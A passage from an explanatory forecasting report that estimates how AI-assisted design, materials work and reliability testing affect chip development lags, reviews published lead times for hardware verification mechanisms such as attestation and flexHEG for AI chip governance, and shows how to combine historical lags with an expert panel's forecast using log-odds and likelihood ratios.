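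Companies that sell design software report even larger gains. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites Synopsys's claim of reaching checked RTL code up to 50 times faster and Cadence's claim that one checking loop shrank from five weeks to under a day. He warns that each figure covers one selected task and does not measure the time saved on a whole chip.

If writing the design takes 20 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the writing then takes 1 per cent of the original project time, while everything else still takes 80 per cent. The project is 19 per cent shorter. Even if the writing took no time at all, the project would be only 20 per cent shorter.

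Wang also gives three scenarios for the next three to five years, based on assumed shares of project time and assumed speed-ups. The next table applies the middle scenario to a 36-month project, which is the top of the range *Design Conductor* gives for the usual time to bring a leading-edge chip to market (18 to 36 months).

| Stage | Share of time | Months now | Assumed speed-up | Months afterwards |
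|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL code | 15% | 5.4 | 4 times | 1.4 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 12.6 | 2 times | 6.3 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 7.2 | 1.25 times | 5.8 |
| Manufacture, assembly and production tests | 20% | 7.2 | 1.03 times | 7.0 |
| Testing and qualifying the finished chip | 10% | 3.6 | 1.2 times | 3.0 |
| Added work to manage and approve the evidence | – | – | – | 1.1 |
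| Total (rounded) | 100% | 36 | | 24.5 |

The project becomes 32 per cent shorter, or almost a year. Wang's cautious scenario shortens it by 14 per cent, or five months, and the most ambitious by 50 per cent, or 18 months. None of these inputs is measured, but Wang's assumption that *verification* (checking that a design does what it should) takes half of the time before manufacture is at least plausible. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, an industry survey, reports that verification takes roughly half of project time.

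#### What the industry survey shows

The same survey gives a wider view than one company's chip because it covers 604 people who work on chip projects. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of them say they use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9 per cent say they have integrated it broadly. They most often name higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits, but these are opinions, and most projects are still behind schedule.

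One result that points the other way is the fall in *first-silicon success*, which means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports it for 5 per cent of projects, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Harry Foster, who runs the study, warns against naming a single cause. Chips now contain more processors and software, and have to meet more safety and security requirements. Siemens sells verification tools, and the respondents may not represent the industry. Still, AI use had become common by the time the rate fell, so it has not yet visibly improved first attempts.

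Failed first attempts can cancel much of the time saved in design. Making a wafer (the silicon disc that holds many chips) took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 for advanced processes, according to 2021 figures from an industry association cited by Wang. A company that has to remake its chip therefore loses at least three to five months, plus the time to find and fix the fault. Large technology companies may be especially exposed. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that the decline in first-attempt success up to 2024 was steepest among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own. Even Jalapeño went through a second version, which reportedly does up to 25 per cent more work per watt than the first.

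### Why AI hardware could take as long as before

A chip factory runs a fixed sequence of hundreds of steps, and a new material has to survive every step that follows it without harming the other parts of the chip. Copper needed a barrier layer for this reason. Engineers learn by making wafers, measuring them and adjusting the recipe. A wafer takes 12 to 20 weeks to make, so they can complete about three or four full rounds a year. If a new material needs 20 rounds in sequence (an assumed number), the work takes roughly five to eight years. Engineers can shorten some rounds by testing a few steps on partly built wafers, and a rich company can try many recipes in parallel, but a round that depends on the previous round's result has to wait for it.

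OpenAI's team moved fast partly by avoiding such problems. Ho says the timing of the company's later chips will depend on how mature the underlying technologies are, and he doubts the company will repeat the nine-month pace on consecutive chips. His experience supports a short lag for chips that use proven technology, but it doesn't help estimate how long unproven technology will take.

Software ties customers to existing chips. Most AI programs run on GPUs, and developers have spent years tuning code for them. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) add in *AI+HW 2035* that AI methods change over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to plan for programs that nobody has written yet. A chip that took eight years to develop may suit a kind of model no longer in use. AI could weaken this barrier, though. Ho says his team was shocked by how much OpenAI's coding tool improved at optimising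 the low-level programs that run on Jalapeño. If AI can move software cheaply to an unfamiliar chip, more chips become ready substitutes, which could matter more for market introduction than faster circuit design.

Reliability tests take calendar time. Laboratories can speed up some kinds of wear with heat and high voltage, but they first have to know how the part fails, which they may not know for a new device. In Wang's most ambitious scenario, post-manufacture testing is only a third shorter. He also describes an NXP study that proposed dropping 42 to 74 per cent of the tests on some chips. Dropping a quick test saves little time, and dropping any test may let faulty chips reach customers.

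#### Scarce memory and improving rivals

Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory can't meet demand, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects the average price to rise by 121 per cent in 2027. It also describes OpenAI's chief executive touring Asia in search of memory and factory capacity. A start-up with a better processor has to compete with buyers like OpenAI for the same parts. However, the shortage favours new devices that need less of this memory.

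A shortage of power or buildings can also delay the deployment of a finished chip. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed an unconfirmed report that OpenAI was still negotiating for a site to hold about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. The site's owner was seeking billions of dollars in loans at interest rates in the high teens. If Shan and colleagues' dates are right, the chip had taped out about a year earlier. OpenAI was already running some of the chips internally, but large-scale deployment was still only planned.

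A new device also has to beat the chips on sale when it arrives, which will be better than those its inventors measured it against. Suppose existing chips double in efficiency every two years. A device with a fourfold advantage in the laboratory loses it in four years, and even a tenfold advantage lasts less than seven. AI tools may make this worse for newcomers, because Nvidia and Google can use them too. If AI cuts a year from everyone's design work, established digital chips will improve sooner, but a device held up by materials problems won't arrive any earlier.

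Faster chip design mostly helps chips whose remaining work is design, so evidence of it isn't enough to forecast when unfamiliar hardware will arrive.

### Matching each stage to its own past cases

A forecaster can split the remaining work into stages and look for past cases of each one, instead of applying the whole lag from a single field.

1. *List what remains.* Start from the device's present condition and write down every stage before the chosen end event. Leave out stages it has already passed.
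2. *Find cases with the same cause of delay.* They may come from different fields. For a laser that has to last for years in a data centre, optical cables are a better guide than digital AI chips.
3. *Give each stage a range.* Note which stages can overlap. Speeding up a stage brings the date forward only if other work is waiting for it.
4. *Ask what could shorten the stage.* Money pays for parallel work, spare equipment and reserved capacity. AI shortens work that people do at a computer. Neither can produce a twelve-month record of uptime in six months.
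5. *Allow for repeats.* Estimate the chance that a failure sends the device back a stage, and how long the second attempt would take.
6. *Check the total.* Compare it with complete lags for similar devices. If the total is shorter than nearly all of them, find a specific reason or lengthen it.

The last step matters because a list of stages is an inside view and can omit delays that nobody foresaw.

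The table suggests past cases for three kinds of device.

| Stage | Digital chip, new architecture | Photonic processor | Device that needs a new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Already in place | Silicon photonic links | Copper wiring, FinFETs, EUV lithography |
| Design and verification | Google's TPU, Jalapeño | Jalapeño for the digital parts, photonic links for the optical ones | As for a digital chip, once the process is stable |
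| Software | The TPU if the maker is the user, rivals to GPUs if it sells to others | Rivals to GPUs, with extra work on limited precision | Depends on how the device computes |
| Reliability | Earlier data-centre chips | Optical cables, then cloud pilots | Earlier changes of transistor or wiring material |
| Most useful help | AI and a committed buyer | Money for pilots and production | Money for parallel trials |

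#### A digital chip with a new architecture

For this part of the forecast, the usual 18 to 36 months from the decision to pay for the chip is a fair starting point. Wang's middle scenario would shorten that to about 12 to 24 months, though a failed first attempt could add back half a year. Lags from power stations don't apply because no new process has to mature.

It is much harder to predict when a company will decide to pay for a chip. *Design Conductor* puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, which rules out many designs with small markets. If AI lowers that cost, companies may build chips they would otherwise never have built. In a cure model, this would raise the share of chips that ever arrive, as well as shortening the wait for those that do. Lower costs could greatly help a design that has gone nine years without a product because nobody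 would fund it, but they would not help one that nobody needs. IBM's TrueNorth shows that a chip can be easy to manufacture and still lack a market.

#### A photonic processor

Wang limits his analysis to digital circuits, so a forecaster should not take 32 per cent off the time a photonic chip needs. AI can help with the chip's digital control circuits and compiler, but signal conversion and lost light are physical limits. With faster design work, engineers may only learn sooner that a particular layout can't overcome them.

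Silicon photonic links took 12 years to reach volume use. They are a good guide to packaging lasers and making optical parts in quantity, but a poorer guide to optical arithmetic, because it needs more precise signals than links do.

Most of these stages are partly complete for a processor that, like Q.ANT's, is already in a customer's data centre. If the National Academies' range of 2 to 5 years for integration applies, and integration starts with the cloud pilot of November 2026, reliable deployment would come between late 2028 and late 2031. Both conditions are guesses. The forecast also depends on the pilot succeeding and production expanding at the same time. Patel and Singh judge that photonic computing is not ready for the largest AI models, which is a reason to favour the later years or to limit the forecast to smaller tasks.

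#### A device that needs a new material

Past lags apply best to new chip materials and transistor designs, because the main cause of delay, the need for repeated trials, has hardly changed. Copper wiring and FinFETs each took more than a decade to become products, and carbon-nanotube logic was still at the research stage after two decades. More money and better simulations might reduce the number of trials, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

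AI-assisted circuit design belongs at the end of this sequence, since designers need a stable process before they can finish a product. Taking 32 per cent off the whole 23-year FinFET lag would remove more than seven years. A chip design project lasts about three years at most, so shortening it by 32 per cent would save no more than about one year.

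## Forecasts for security and verification hardware in AI chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms need no new transistor material. Their designers want to combine security circuits that chips already contain with a small extra processor and a protective case, so the lead times of digital chips are a better guide than those of FinFETs. But unlike most chips, these devices also have to keep working when the chip's owner doesn't want them to.

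Governments need to know when such devices will be ready. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip after export. The restrictions therefore apply regardless of the buyer or the purpose. A treaty limiting the training of AI models would raise a similar problem, because each side would want to check the other's data centres without exposing its own secrets.

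In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that human inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. Negotiators might wait for such devices if they expect them in two years, but have to settle the inspectors' access first if they expect them in fifteen.

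### What the devices would do

*Attestation* lets a chip prove something about the work it has done. The chip signs a statement with a secret key stored inside it, and an outsider checks the signature. For example, a chip could attest that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing any details of the model. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features. Google uses such features to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

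A server at a known place could also roughly locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

Both functions depend on protecting the chip's key and circuits from interference. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows an inspector that someone has tried to open it. A *tamper-proof* one also responds automatically, for instance by erasing the key or disabling the chip, so inspectors don't need to visit as often.

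The most ambitious proposal, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (flexHEG), combines all of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could verify claims or enforce rules set by its owner or a group of states. The second part of the study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers adding such functions by designing them into new hardware, retrofitting existing hardware, or changing only the firmware or software.

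In theory, cryptographic software could prove some of the same claims without new hardware. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call those methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### The published lead times

The January 2024 CNAS report gave the most influential estimate. CNAS compared the features of existing AI chips with an example design and judged that moderate effort could close most of the gaps. The main difficulty was physical security, which CNAS estimated leading firms could make adequate with 18 months to 4 years of work. The security needed depends on who might interfere with the chip, and CNAS distinguished three levels of threat. It also wrote that developing and deploying the devices would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

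According to the August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a consolidated research effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, about 16 months later. In an interim report the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) expected research and development to take several years. These forecasts can both be right, because a prototype can work long before it is secure enough to sell. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be.

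Scher and Thiergart drew on earlier literature and conversations with experts to estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a secure processor and enclosure that could sit beside existing AI chips, and another year to mass-produce and fit them. They estimated two to five years for the main flexHEG design. These figures assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

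*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the newest assessment, reviewed the literature on 20 mechanisms and rated the readiness of each. It repeats CNAS's schedule of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment, and adds no new lead time.

| Source | Basis | End event | Estimate | Stated condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Review of features in existing chips | Adequate hardware security | 18 months to 4 years | Leading firms do the work |
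| *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* | Developers' plan | Compelling prototypes | End of 2025 | A consolidated research effort |
| Petrie and colleagues (interim report) | Design study | Completed research and development | Several years | Achievable security uncertain |
| Scher and Thiergart (device beside existing chips) | Literature and experts | Mass-produced and fitted | 2 to 3 years | Very strong political will, low confidence |
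| Scher and Thiergart (main flexHEG design) | Literature and experts | Designed and implemented | 2 to 5 years | Same |
| Ansari | CNAS estimate | Wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years in total | Same basis as CNAS |

The table contains fewer independent opinions than rows. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the CNAS (2024) report, and Aarne also co-wrote both flexHEG studies. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS and flexHEG work and thank James Petrie, who led the flexHEG studies, for discussion or feedback. The errors in these forecasts are therefore likely to be correlated.

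### Four dates that are easy to confuse

A policymaker who hears that verification hardware is "two to five years away" could be thinking of any of four events.

1. *Prototype.* This is a laboratory demonstration, perhaps with parts that would not survive a serious attack.
2. *Tested product.* Customers can buy the device, and independent experts have tried to defeat it at the level of security its users need.
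3. *Adoption.* A government requires the device, or large buyers choose it.
4. *Coverage.* Most AI chips in use have it.

The flexHEG memo gives a date for the first event, and CNAS gives a range for the technical part of the second. Scher and Thiergart's estimates cover development through implementation but take the political side of adoption for granted. None of these sources gives a probability of adoption.

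The starting points differ as well. The CNAS range starts when leading firms begin serious work, not when the report came out in January 2024. If the firms start in January 2027, adequate security would arrive between July 2028 and January 2031. Wide deployment would take four more years, arriving between July 2032 and January 2035. Each year without a committed effort delays all of these dates by a year.

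#### When adoption depends on policy

Petrie and colleagues expected demand to come from AI companies, which want to protect their models from theft, and from the United States, which wanted more control over exported chips. In their April 2025 report, they described new American export rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, that would require extensive security at some foreign data centres from 2026. They suggested that governments could later make verification hardware compulsory at such sites. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

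A similar reversal affected a possible use that CNAS had described. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, and chips could have helped to verify those reports. Ansari notes that a new order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Each reversal removed a reason for companies to build the devices, though neither made them harder to build.

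#### How long coverage takes

Scher and Thiergart say new AI chips would take over a year to make up a large share of computing power, while Ansari cites a CNAS figure of four years. Part of the gap could be because the two estimates are for different levels of coverage.

Suppose every new chip has the device from a certain day, and nobody retrofits or retires old chips. If total computing power doubles every year, the new chips provide half of it after one year and 90 per cent after 3.3 years. The number of chips grows more slowly than computing power, because each generation is faster. If the number grows by 30 per cent a year, an assumed figure, half of all chips have the device after 2.6 years and 90 per cent after 8.8 years.

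So chips with the new hardware can provide most of the computing power years before they make up most of the chips in use. A treaty might need nearly complete coverage, which would take longer still unless owners retired or retrofitted their old chips. Retrofitting avoids the wait for new chips, but it requires first finding the old ones and getting physical access to them.

### What existed by late 2026

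Attestation had advanced furthest. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, already supported *confidential computing*, features that protect data during processing and let the chip attest to its own state. Nvidia has also developed optional software that checks a chip's location. Both products were built for customers who want them to work, and confidential computing has not been shown to withstand a determined government, as a treaty between rivals would require.

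Secure enclosures for AI chips were much less mature. Alongside their interim report, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. Developers appear to have demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, well before the memo's deadline.

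Whether the memo's aim was met depends on what "compelling prototypes" means. The components ranged from technology readiness level 2 to 6, and the developers wanted all of them at level 7 or above by the end of the effort. An early demonstration falls well short of that. In July 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many verification technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested". Their list of things still to develop included tamper-proof server enclosures and suitable devices for monitoring traffic between chips. In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip metering of computation, including the flexHEG design, in a category for ideas at levels 2 to 3 that lack working prototypes.

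That rating may be too low, because Ansari relied on published work and chose the more cautious figure where sources disagreed. Even so, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the complete, secure system that the memo described. The memo's stronger aim was probably missed, although a simple proof of concept was probably achieved.

The missed forecast is ambiguous evidence about the developers' judgement. They had made it conditional on a consolidated research effort, and if that condition was not met, the forecast was never properly tested. The work seems to have had only a few million dollars in funding and to have stalled by early 2026. Two flexHEG developers called for a dedicated public research programme in a piece published by IFP, another Washington think tank, which suggests that they did not think existing efforts were enough. The schedule was ambitious even so. Among the twelve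 NASA technologies with complete records, the fastest climb from level 4 to level 8 took 1.9 years, and that was for airport software.

### Two precedents

A *trusted platform module* is a small security chip in a personal computer. It stores keys and can attest to which software the computer started with, so it resembles the attestation part of a hardware-enabled mechanism. The dates here mark commonly cited milestones.

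| Event | Year | Years since first specification |
|---|---|---|
| An industry alliance publishes the first specification | 2001 | 0 |
| IBM sells laptops with a compliant chip | 2002 | 1 |
| US Department of Defense requires the modules in its new computers | 2007 | 6 |
| Microsoft requires version 2.0 in new Windows 10 computers | 2016 | 15 |
| Windows 11, which requires version 2.0, overtakes Windows 10 in use | 2025 | 24 |

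The first product came quickly, partly because IBM had already been selling computers with its own security chip. Adoption and coverage took far longer. The last row overstates the wait for coverage, since many computers running Windows 10 also had a module. But for years many owners never switched their modules on, so a count of installed chips would overstate how many were in use.

The module's task was easier in one respect, because it mainly protects a computer's owner against other people, whereas a verification device must show other people that the owner has not interfered with it.

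Equipment for nuclear inspections is closer to that purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, approves instruments before its inspectors use them routinely. One such instrument measures gamma rays around spent reactor fuel and produces an image showing whether any fuel rods are missing. Researchers working with Finland's nuclear regulator reported on the method in 1993, and the IAEA approved an instrument based on it in 2017. The lag was 24 years, though demand for the instrument was small and no competitor was trying to build one first.

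Including equipment that never reached routine use helps limit survivorship bias. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check material from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' designs. Like a flexHEG, the equipment had to produce a trustworthy result while hiding the underlying data. Russian engineers demonstrated a working system in 2009, but no agreement has brought it into use. It is therefore a censored case, with a lag of at least 17 years from demonstration.

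These three cases can't show a typical lag for AI chips, because they are too few and weren't chosen systematically. In two of them, though, a working device existed long before anyone required it, and the delay had little to do with engineering.

### Engineering plans or best-case schedules

The published estimates are somewhat credible as engineering plans. The guarantee processor can be much simpler and slower than the AI chip beside it, so a factory could make it with an older process. Open-source designs for secure processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist. The extra circuitry can also be small. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The total would be fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

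On this view, a 24-year lag taken from the history of personal computers or nuclear inspections would be misleading, because a few companies design most AI chips and large customers replace them often, while millions of separate buyers replaced their personal computers slowly. CNAS adds that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could put the devices in all new advanced chips if they agreed to. It also proposes starting with firmware, then moving to tamper-evident hardware and finally to tamper-proof hardware. Each stage could be useful before the next was ready.

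These forecasts could instead be best-case schedules from a few people who want the devices built. Like the promised dates in the US Army data, they describe how long the work should take if the money, staff and cooperation arrive. But advocacy could bias them in either direction, because a very long lead time makes the proposal look useless and a very short one makes funding it now less urgent. Petrie and colleagues use the expected delay of several years as a reason to start soon.

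A better reason to expect delays is that security takes longer to test than speed. Engineers can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but they can only gain confidence in its security by having skilled people attack it and then fixing the flaws they find. A serious flaw may require a new design and another round of tests. CNAS recommends programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress.

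Rival states also need to trust the same device, even if one of them made it. Petrie and colleagues imagine experts from each side reviewing the designs, taking apart samples and supervising separate production lines. Much of that work would happen after the first product had been tested. If the experts found a problem, the chips already installed might need replacing.

The estimates are therefore most useful for dating a prototype and a tested product. A prototype is plausible within a year or two of a funded start, because developers have most of the parts. For a tested product, the CNAS range of 18 months to 4 years is a reasonable starting point if a leading chip company commits to the work, but the lower end leaves little time to recover from a failed security test. A device meant to resist a hostile state would probably take close to four years or longer.

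The probability that a company will start developing the hardware has to be estimated separately from how long development will take. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a leading company starts a serious effort by the end of 2028, and a 60 per cent chance that such an effort produces a tested product within four years. The chance of reaching a product by this route by the end of 2032 is then at least 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. The published lead times are relevant only to the second figure. Reading "18 months to 4 years" as an unconditional forecast amounts to setting the first to 100 per cent.

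## Combining lags and expert judgement into one forecast

Based on past lags, the hypothetical chip has about an 11 per cent chance of being on sale by the end of year 14, assuming half of such chips ever reach the market. The 12 volunteers on the panel put the chance at 40 per cent on average. A data centre owner deciding whether to plan for the chip needs a single number, and the right way to combine the two estimates depends on what the panelists already knew about the lags.

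### Averaging in log-odds

The plain average of the two probabilities is 26 per cent. Many forecasters average *log-odds* instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

1. *Convert both figures.* The lag-based figure is 11.4 per cent before rounding, so its log-odds are ln(0.114 / 0.886) = −2.05. For the panel, ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41.
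2. *Average them.* (−2.05 − 0.41) / 2 = −1.23.
3. *Convert back.* The odds are e^−1.23 = 0.292, and 0.292 / 1.292 is about 23 per cent.

A forecaster who trusts the lags more can count them twice. The average is then (2 × −2.05 − 0.41) / 3 = −1.50, which converts to about 18 per cent.

The case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore treats log-odds as units of evidence. If several experts start from the same probability, the average of their log-odds is the log-odds of an imaginary expert who received evidence of average strength.

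The choice of averaging method changes the chip's forecast by only three points, but it matters more when one estimate is near zero. If the lags had given 0.1 per cent, the plain average with the panel would be 20 per cent and the log-odds average 2.5 per cent. The lower figure is better if the 0.1 per cent reflects real knowledge, but worse if it is just the tail of a curve fitted to 13 cases.

Some evidence suggests that log-odds work well in practice. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method based on log-odds with more than 1,300 experts and 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used alternatives. However, their method also pushes the average towards 0 or 100 per cent, so the result does not show that plain log-odds averaging is best. Forecasting geopolitical events is also very different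 from making five-year forecasts about chips.

### What the weights mean

Equal weights sound neutral, but they imply a claim about how well the panel can predict. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) makes this explicit by adding two steps to reference class forecasting. After placing a project within the range of past outcomes, the planner estimates the correlation between such placements and what actually happens, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The planner then moves the estimate towards the class average. If a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways averaged $7 billion and the correlation is 0.6, the corrected estimate in billions is

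7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = 5.2.

The formula is meant for quantities such as cost, but a forecaster can adapt it to log-odds. With a correlation of *r*, the chip's log-odds are −2.05 + *r* × (−0.41 + 2.05). Setting *r* to 0.5 reproduces the 23 per cent from equal weights, and a third reproduces the 18 per cent.

Ideally *r* would come from the record of the panel's earlier predictions, but this panel has no record. It is also small and self-selected, and its four highest answers came from people with a stake in the chip. These are reasons to prefer 18 per cent to 23, but they don't establish that a third is the right value for *r*.

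Practitioners sometimes use a simpler correction. In 2004, reviewers of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh used cost overruns on 46 comparable rail projects to raise the promoters' base estimate from £255 million to £357 million. An organiser would need a list of earlier panels on similar devices, and a record of what became of each device, to correct a panel's forecast in the same way.

### When the experts have already used the lags

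The organiser briefed the panelists on past lags before they answered. If they started at about 11 per cent and moved up to 40 because of what they know about this chip, the 40 per cent already includes the lags, and averaging it with 11 per cent counts them twice.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) describes the same error in averages of forecasts from experts who share a base rate. Each expert's answer includes the base rate, so the average stays too close to it. The paper also cites a condition, satisfied by many combination methods, that someone who hears from a single calibrated expert and knows nothing the expert doesn't should adopt that expert's probability. If the panel were as good as one calibrated expert who had used the lags properly, the forecast would be 40 per cent.

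Few people would trust 12 volunteers that far. A forecaster can still go below 40 per cent, but only because of doubt about the panel's judgement, since the lags add no new information. Evidence that the panel had a good track record would then justify moving to 40 per cent, whereas a forecaster who believed the lags were separate evidence would keep averaging them in.

We can't tell from two forecasts alone how much information they share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example. A basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. It lands heads, so the probability that it has two heads is 2/3. If two people saw that flip and both report 2/3, the combined forecast should still be 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the coin, and both flips were heads, the combined forecast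 should be 4/5, but averaging their reports still gives 2/3.

No choice of weights fully solves this problem. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a weighted average has to give too much weight to what the forecasters share or too little to what each knows alone. Some forecasters compensate by *extremising*, which usually means pushing the average further from 50 per cent. That would lower the chip's 23 per cent. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead measure extremeness from the base rate, here 11 per cent, so extremising would raise the forecast. They also find that shared information weakens the case for extremising and can reverse it. With only two figures, one of them a base rate, it is safer to leave the average unchanged.

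Log-odds averaging is also the wrong way to combine probabilities based on different assumptions when only one assumption can be true. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that half of such chips eventually arrive and that all of them do. If half arrive, 938 of 1,000 chips will not have arrived after nine years, and 107 of those will arrive in the next five. If all arrive, the figures are 876 and 214. The chance that a chip still awaited after nine years arrives in the next five is therefore (107 + 214) / (938 + 876), or about 18 per cent. This is a weighted average of the two probabilities, 11 and 24 per cent, with slightly more weight on the first because a nine-year wait is more likely if only half of the chips ever arrive.

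### Treating the panel's answer as evidence

Another approach starts from the lags and adjusts the forecast for the panel's answer. The starting probability, or *prior*, is 11.4 per cent, which means odds of 0.129. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how often panels give this answer about chips that arrive in time, divided by how often they give it about chips that don't.

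Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of the devices that arrived in time had received an average panel forecast of about 40 per cent, as had 15 per cent of those that did not arrive in time. The likelihood ratio is 30/15, or 2, so the odds double to 0.257 and the forecast becomes 20 per cent.

Without such a record, the forecaster can estimate the ratio by dividing the panelists' final odds by their starting odds. The result measures the strength of the evidence they added, provided they judged that evidence correctly.

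| Panel's starting point | Likelihood ratio | Updated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, the lag-based figure if half of chips arrive | 5.2 | 40% |
| 24%, the lag-based figure if all chips arrive | 2.1 | 21% |
| 40%, so they learned nothing from the details | 1 | 11% |
| 50%, with no base rate at all | 0.67 | 8% |

The 8 per cent is lower than both original figures because someone who starts at 50 per cent and ends at 40 has found mild evidence against the chip. *Combining Expert Judgments* derives a related rule for forecasts of a continuous quantity, in which the decision-maker multiplies a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own and rescales the result. Applying that rule directly to a yes-or-no question also makes 50 per cent neutral and gives 8 per cent.

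Equal weights imply a ratio of about 2.3, close to the ratio in the row that starts at 24 per cent, so they are a reasonable approximation if the panelists had mainly heard about technologies that succeeded. The organiser can check whether this is true by also asking each panelist how many of all similar devices that have gone nine years without a product go on sale in the next five years.

### Which assumption matters most

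The 18-year median may be too long for this chip. If it uses an established factory process and has a committed buyer, 9 years might be closer. With a 9-year median, 50 per cent of the chips that ever arrive do so by year 9 and 76.9 per cent by year 14, because (ln 14 − ln 9) / 0.6 = 0.736. The difference, 26.9 per cent, is the share that arrives in the five-year window.

If every chip eventually arrives, halving the median raises the chance from 24 per cent to 26.9 / 50, or about 54 per cent.

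The change is much smaller if only half of the chips ever reach the market. Out of 1,000 chips, 250 have arrived by year 9 and 750 are still waiting, including 500 that will never arrive. About 135 of the 750 arrive in the next five years, which is 18 per cent, up from 11 per cent. The increase is limited because only 250 of the 750 (33 per cent) will ever arrive, compared with 47 per cent under the longer median.

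| Share that ever arrives | Median lag | Lag-based figure | Combined with the panel, equal weights | Combined, double weight on lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 18 years | 5.5% | 16% | 12% |
| A quarter | 9 years | 8% | 19% | 14% |
| Half | 18 years | 11% | 23% | 18% |
| Half | 9 years | 18% | 28% | 24% |
| All | 18 years | 24% | 32% | 29% |
| All | 9 years | 54% | 47% | 49% |

The forecast also depends on the panel's figure of 40 per cent. The coin-toss interval for the panel's median ran from 15 to 65 per cent, and using those limits instead of 40 moves the equal-weights forecast from 23 per cent to 13 or 33. If the 48 people who didn't reply would have averaged 20 per cent, the figure for the whole group would be 24 per cent and the forecast would fall to 17.

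The most important unknown is still the share of such chips that are ever deployed. Raising it from half to all adds 13 points to the lag-based figure, while halving the median lag adds 7, and the effect of the median lag itself depends on this share. The share is also harder to measure, because few people keep records of abandoned devices.

The panel may be more useful for estimating the chance that the chip eventually arrives than for naming a date. With an 18-year median lag, the lag-based figure can't exceed 24 per cent even if the chip is certain to arrive eventually, so a panelist who answers 40 per cent must expect a shorter lag. If the panel, asked separately, put the chance of eventual arrival at 70 per cent and the forecaster kept the 18-year lags for the timing, the result would be 0.7 × 0.24, or about 17 per cent. This method avoids most of the double counting because it uses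 the lags for the date and the experts for the chance of arrival.

### News that should change the forecast

A likelihood ratio can also measure how strong a piece of news is as evidence. An event is strong evidence if it happens much more often to chips that are about to reach the market than to other chips. The ratios in the next table are invented, and each row starts from a probability of 23 per cent.

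| News | Assumed ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A customer that tested evaluation units orders more | 4 | 54% |
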